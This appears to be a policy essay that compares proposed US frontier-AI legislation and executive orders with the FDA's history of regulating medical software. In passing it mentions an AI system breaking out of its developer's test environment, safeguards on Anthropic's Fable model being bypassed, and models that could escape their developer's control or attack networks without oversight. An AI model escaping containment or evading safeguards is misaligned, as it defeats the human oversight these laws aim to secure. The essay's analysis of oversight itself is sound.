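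The bias toward caution is real, and Javorsky concedes it. But the comparison of times is misleading, because most of those 10 to 15 years go to discovery and trials, and the FDA's own review usually takes about a year or less. Under Trump's order, the government can ask for up to 30 days with a model before the developer's first outside partners get it. For a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, the full 30 days is 7 to 10 percent of its life, which is a significant drawback but not a decisive one. The propranolol example also depends on trials that showed beta blockers save lives. Without similar evidence for a new model, nobody can say how many people a month's delay would hurt.

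Opponents also worry about capture, when an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. AI Now, which shares this concern, cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and notes that Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI regulator might have a further conflict of interest if it had to rent computers from the companies whose models it was testing. Congress could fund the agency directly and restrict where its officials work afterward, but the agency would then struggle to hire people who can earn far more at an AI company.

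Informal oversight can be worse than formal approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an FDA for AI but argues that such an agency would at least have to give reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. He thinks the government did none of this when it restricted Anthropic's models.

The complaint that approval protects big companies is partly right. Javorsky accepts that the cost of drug regulation keeps many small firms from bringing their own drugs to market. This matters less for the largest models, because a startup that can't afford the tests couldn't afford to train such a model. It would matter much more if the rules also covered everyone who adapts an existing model. According to Axios, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both now want Washington to regulate them, and people can reasonably wonder whether they'd also welcome fewer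 competitors.

Thierer and Chilson's argument about speech is harder to answer. AI models produce text, and American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires government permission to publish. AI Now thinks a rule on sales might hold up better in court than one on marketing. The courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. In 2025, the judge in the Character.AI lawsuit declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. A regulator has a fairly good answer to the objection if it tests whether a model can break into a power grid, but not if it tests whether the model's political answers are accurate.

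Some opponents would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Thierer and Chilson point out that judging a self-driving truck takes different expertise from judging a music program, and that existing agencies already have much of it. Stoica (2026), a computer scientist, similarly argues that regulators should focus more on what a system does in practice than on its inherent capability. This approach would work well for a hiring tool or a program that reads X-rays. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which can give medical advice without being classed as a medical device, and it would not address a model that breaks into someone's computers before release.

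## What the medical precedent predicts for frontier AI rules

Congress hasn't passed an approval law for frontier AI, but several bills are pending, and President Trump, a few states and the European Union have already made other kinds of rules. Medical software spent decades at a similar stage, with drafts and promises from the FDA but no law of its own. If frontier AI goes the same way, five things should happen.

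| Prediction | Medical precedent | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions decide who has duties, and the exclusions grow | In 2016 Congress took five kinds of software out of the definition of a device | Undecided |
| Developers get lighter duties when a person supervises the software | Decision support that a clinician can check isn't a device | Undecided |
| Regulators compare new versions with old ones | 510(k) clearance | Contradicted |
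| Regulators study a company's procedures more than its products | The Pre-Cert pilot | Borne out |
| Without a firm statute, policy changes with each administration | The FDA's decision support guidance of 2022 and 2026 | Borne out |

These predictions are inferences from the medical history. Commentators on the frontier AI bills have made some of the same points, but they argue from the bills rather than from the FDA's record with software. A correct prediction would be only weak evidence that the two cases have the same causes, since almost every law has definitions and exemptions.

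### What governments have done so far

Most of these rules build on safety frameworks, which the AI companies came up with themselves. In a framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for, the results that would worry it, and the precautions it would then take. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024.

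In September 2025 California's SB 53 made such frameworks mandatory. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, that December, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2026. Of the three, only the Illinois bill requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

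The White House at first tried to block state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In June 2026 he signed a second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

That same month Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its topics ranged from AI literacy to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 23 they introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors revised it on November 19, so some of the July wording discussed here may be out of date.

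| Measure | Status | Main duty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Evaluate the riskiest models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, New York and Illinois measures | State legislation | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Mainly fines |
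| Trump's June 2026 order | In force | None, because early access is voluntary | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Framework, audits, incident reports, outside verification | Emergency orders |
| Senate draft | No public text as of mid-September | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Could block some releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Framework, incident reports | Emergency authority |
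| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Have a way to shut a model down | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency |

Representative Ted Lieu of California sponsors the last of these, which Roll Call describes in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state laws, the EU's AI Act and the companies' own frameworks up to June 2026. It finds an emerging consensus but continued disagreement over definitions and scope, and warns that such details have often held up legislation, even though they look minor.

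### Who is covered

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

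The July House bill is in some ways broader than California's law and the June draft, which both set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's figure, along with a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A startup that has spent $3 billion on AI but has only $100 million in annual revenue is a large developer under the House bill but not under California's law. The bill is narrower in another way. The definitions listed in Rep. Trahan's office's summary of the June draft include only one tier of large developers, while the July bill adds a higher tier and requires outside verification only for that tier.

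A more worrying problem is that the law could cover fewer companies over time. The Commerce Department official in charge of it could raise the thresholds but not lower them, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is strange because those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today would take about a quarter of that in two years, and a company that trained it then would have no duties under the law. The leading companies would still be covered because they keep training bigger models, but companies a year or two behind them, some of which publish their weights, would not be.

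When Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016, it left the FDA a way to bring some of the excluded software back under regulation. The House bill has no equivalent provision for models below the threshold.

The other place to look for exclusions is the definition of "catastrophic risk," which most of the duties depend on. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of three kinds. The model must give help with certain weapons that isn't publicly available, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. This is how the definition would probably apply to some hypothetical cases:

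| What a model might do | Catastrophic risk under the July bill? |
|---|---|
| Give a group secret know-how for a nerve agent that could kill 200 people | Yes |
| Repeat instructions for the same nerve agent from a public website | No, because the information is already public |
| Shut down a power grid on its own, causing $2 billion in damage | Yes |
| Help with forty separate break-ins that cost $100 million each | No, because no single incident is big enough |
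| Cause a scandal that wipes $5 billion off a company's share price | No, because lost share value isn't property damage |
| Take part in a lawful operation by the US military | No, because lawful federal activity doesn't count |

Some of these exclusions are sensible. The one for public information follows the same logic as the FDA's old practice of leaving "library" software alone. California's earlier law has nearly the same list, so the exclusions have spread from one law to the next but haven't grown yet.

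Other lawmakers have tried to avoid fixed numbers. A bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That definition wouldn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but companies would find it harder to tell whether it covers their models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a compromise in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency keeps a more detailed one up to date. The EU has a similar arrangement. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

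Trump's June order departs furthest from the medical pattern. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the order's classified threshold, though a developer can ask for a ruling on its own model. Because the threshold is secret, developers can't design models to fall just outside it, in the way that WHOOP and its competitors could write their notices to fit the FDA's published wellness guidance. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the threshold is in the right place.

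### When a person is watching

The House bill has a phrase much like "competent human intervention" in the FDA's 1987 draft. A cyberattack by a model falls under the second part of the bill's definition only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention," and California's definition has nearly the same words. The House bill doesn't define what makes oversight meaningful.

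Suppose a security company has an AI agent test its clients' networks, and an employee approves the agent's actions in batches of 200. The agent damages a hospital network, and patients die. The company would argue that a person was overseeing the agent. The studies of clinicians who followed wrong advice suggest that the employee would miss many harmful actions, especially after weeks of harmless batches.

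The phrase is also more dangerous here than in medicine, because a doctor who checks software wants the patient to get better, while a person who supervises a cyberattack may be the attacker. If a criminal approves each step, the attack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model's help amounts to assistance with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, or if the model escapes someone's control.

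A developer's duties depend on how much computation and money it has used, and putting a person in charge of the model doesn't reduce them, contrary to what the medical precedent predicts. Human oversight affects only which dangers the developer has to plan for and report. The EU's AI Act does relax its rules for human review, but only for specific applications, not for general-purpose models. A system in a high-risk area can escape the strict rules if it only improves on work a person has already finished, or does some other minor task. The prediction will get a better test if Congress turns from frontier models to the products that companies build on them.

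### New models and old ones

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification," such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria. The reporting requirement resembles the FDA's rule that a company must file again for a change that could significantly affect safety.

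The bill differs, however, in what the developer has to show, because it has no predicates. For the largest developers, the outside body has to judge whether precautions are adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is closer to premarket approval. If the model later develops new abilities that make a favorable finding wrong, the outside body must tell the government within seven days. A medical device, by contrast, can stay eligible as a predicate even after newer evidence counts against it.

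The companies' own frameworks come closer to the 510(k). In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, which it defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective computation. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase. A company could therefore release a small upgrade based on an earlier model's tests.

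Anthropic's approach isn't as weak as a chain of predicates, because the company compares each model with the last one it fully tested, not the last one it sold. If it had released a model with three times the computation of the last one tested, and then another with three times as much again, the second would have reached nine times the tested level and needed a new full test. With predicates, nine small changes can pass one after another without anyone assessing their combined effect.

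One provision of OpenAI's April 2025 framework looks more like a chain of 510(k) clearances, in which the weakest device on the market can become the standard for everyone who follows. The company said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but a few rounds of such adjustments could still leave every company with weaker protections than any of them began with. The House bill would limit this weakening by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

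So the prediction was wrong about the legislation. The outside bodies could still compare new models with old ones, since they would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the easiest question to answer about a new model is whether it's riskier than the last one.

### Auditing the company

This prediction has held up best. The state laws, the House bill and the SAFE AI Act outline are all built around the developer's written framework. Even an earlier version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's site, began by requiring developers to put a written safety protocol in place before releasing a model.

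The House bill has two checks on the framework. In the yearly audit, an outside firm assesses whether a large developer followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. The second check applies only to the very large developers. What the bill calls an independent verification organization judges whether the framework and the precautions are adequate. This check also covers models that the company uses only internally, which matters because several of the break-ins in the summer of 2026 happened during testing.

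Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the most promising federal proposal so far, partly because it avoids writing technical standards into law. The office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor, similarly says that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator (2026). The FDA hoped for the same kind of flexibility when it tried certifying companies in the Pre-Cert pilot, but it never found out whether companies with good procedures made safer products.

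The bill addresses that problem by requiring a verifier to lose its license if the models it approved lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned about the failure and the developer ignored it. That would work well if failures were common. Suppose a careless verifier approves models that together have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would have about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.98¹⁰), and people would take its record as proof of quality. Near misses would help reveal its carelessness if companies reported them.

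Some other details could weaken the check:

- The developer hires the verifier, although the verifier has to show the government that it is independent of the AI industry.
- Injured people could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.
- A verifier must report at least every six months, but it doesn't have to sign off before a release. A company that releases a model every two months could put out three between reports. The government can order an extra assessment at any time.

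Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that has just reached the top tier's revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a single late report wouldn't hurt it, but a violation that continued for weeks would.

Another proposed federal framework would test the product itself. Its main requirement is that the government's testing center evaluate a model before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But the center couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the center's staffing allowed. Medical software benefited from the same kind of default, staying on sale while the FDA failed to finish a policy.

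The FRONTIER Act could run into the same shortage. Its new Commerce Department office would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license the verifiers, and review every incident report from developers. The bill requires the office to collect fees from developers, but only to cover the cost of the registry. The FDA had similar duties after 1976 and left most of them undone.

Not everyone accepts this approach. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate asking for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signers included Public Citizen, which had fought the 2016 medical law. In November, California also recommended that the state set baseline standards, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. That article's main point applies to most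 of the proposals. Legislators can easily authorize an emergency shutdown, but someone still has to decide in advance what evidence would trigger it and test whether the shutdown works.

### Four policies in three years

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on reporting AI test results. His December 2025 order targeted states that had introduced their own AI rules. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the announcement in the words and actions of Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security.

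Trump planned to sign the new order on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the version he signed on June 2 scaled back. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, and it's hard to say who is right without both texts.

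AI policy changed when the administration did, as predicted, and then changed again under the same president. The FDA's reading of the law on decision support also went back and forth, but over years and within a statute Congress wrote.

### The models that disappeared

Early access under the June order is voluntary, and under the order's text that part cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, the law firm Lathrop GPM reads the order as reinforcing the administration's view that too much regulation must not stifle AI.

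Within weeks, two of the leading American companies held back models at the government's insistence or request. The fullest account here is by Londoño, a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce the rule and had to shut the models down for everyone.

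The worry was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Another private company had raised the problem, and the public learned of it only through the press. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials and that they had assured it the model was safe. Fable came back after private negotiations, with new limits that more often send users' requests to a less capable model. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. As far as the public record shows, the request wasn't an order, but OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing a rival lose its best models overnight.

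Londoño complains mainly that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe enough again, and less that the government acted. He calls the result a licensing system in disguise. Cato opposes licensing in general, and part of his account relies on Anthropic's version of events, so the evidence may have been better than he suggests.

The administration says in the order that it refuses to hold back innovation with burdensome rules, and that advanced AI raises new security concerns that call for coordinated action across the government. It could argue that the Fable episode is consistent with both statements, because export controls limit who may have a technology and don't amount to approving a product. The distinction made no difference to Anthropic's American customers, who lost the model too.

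Medical software offers no obvious parallel to the White House stopping a product without an approval law, because the FDA had a law that covered most software and mostly chose not to use it. The closest match is Elixir Sulfanilamide, which the FDA could pursue only for its misleading name. In both cases officials used a law made for another purpose because no law fit the danger. In 1937, though, the deaths made the reason for acting plain to everyone, and Congress passed a proper law the next year.

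The FRONTIER Act would give the government a proper power in place of the borrowed one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," even one that a company uses only internally. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the limits:

- A provisional order would expire after 45 days.
- A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.
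- The developer could get a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.
- Congress would receive every order.

This procedure, which includes a hearing, would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would answer most of Londoño's objections, but only if the government admitted that catastrophic risk was its reason. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and use export controls again.

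Senate negotiators, led by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, are considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. Their draft would also require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks, who said the extent of the power was still under discussion.

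### Where the comparison is weakest

Medical software comes from thousands of companies, and the FDA never had the staff to review it all. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the act covers only a "handful of companies." The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private firms could. If so, a shortage of staff would be the government's choice, because a few hundred good people might be enough, which was never true for medical devices.

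Governments also want to use frontier models themselves, whereas the FDA has no such interest in ECG software. Under the June order, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure may get access to the most capable models to defend their networks. A government that relies on a company's models has a reason to keep others from getting them, but also a reason not to hurt the company. The medical history offers little evidence about which reason will prove stronger.

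Security failures are also easier to notice. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The earlier explanation based on the FDA's reputation therefore predicts firmer action on frontier AI than on medical software, and the Fable episode is at least consistent with that.

AI developers are also asking for rules, including OpenAI, which called for mandatory ones in September 2026. Their support for regulation matters less than whether they support a rule that could stop their own products. Medical software companies asked for a law too, and the one they got removed much of their software from the FDA's authority.

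The most likely trade is federal rules in return for an end to state ones. The June draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years. The sponsors' summary of the July bill gives no expiry date for the override and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override of state law. In the SAFE AI Act outline, by contrast, the federal rules are a minimum that states can exceed, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

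In device law, as the Lohr and Riegel cases showed, federal protection from state lawsuits came with a federal review of the product's safety. Under the House bill, AI developers would get some of that protection in return for a review of their procedures, but states could still enforce their general laws and regulate how people use AI.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start over. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. A week earlier, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected senators to introduce a safety bill within days. The SAFE AI Act isn't a bill yet, and Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, says they are still taking advice on the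 text.

If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their laws and the White House keeps its improvised powers. That leaves AI companies worse off than medical software companies were before 2016, when the FDA's restraint at least worked in their favor. An AI company that can lose a model overnight has more reason than they did to want a statute, even a fairly strict one.
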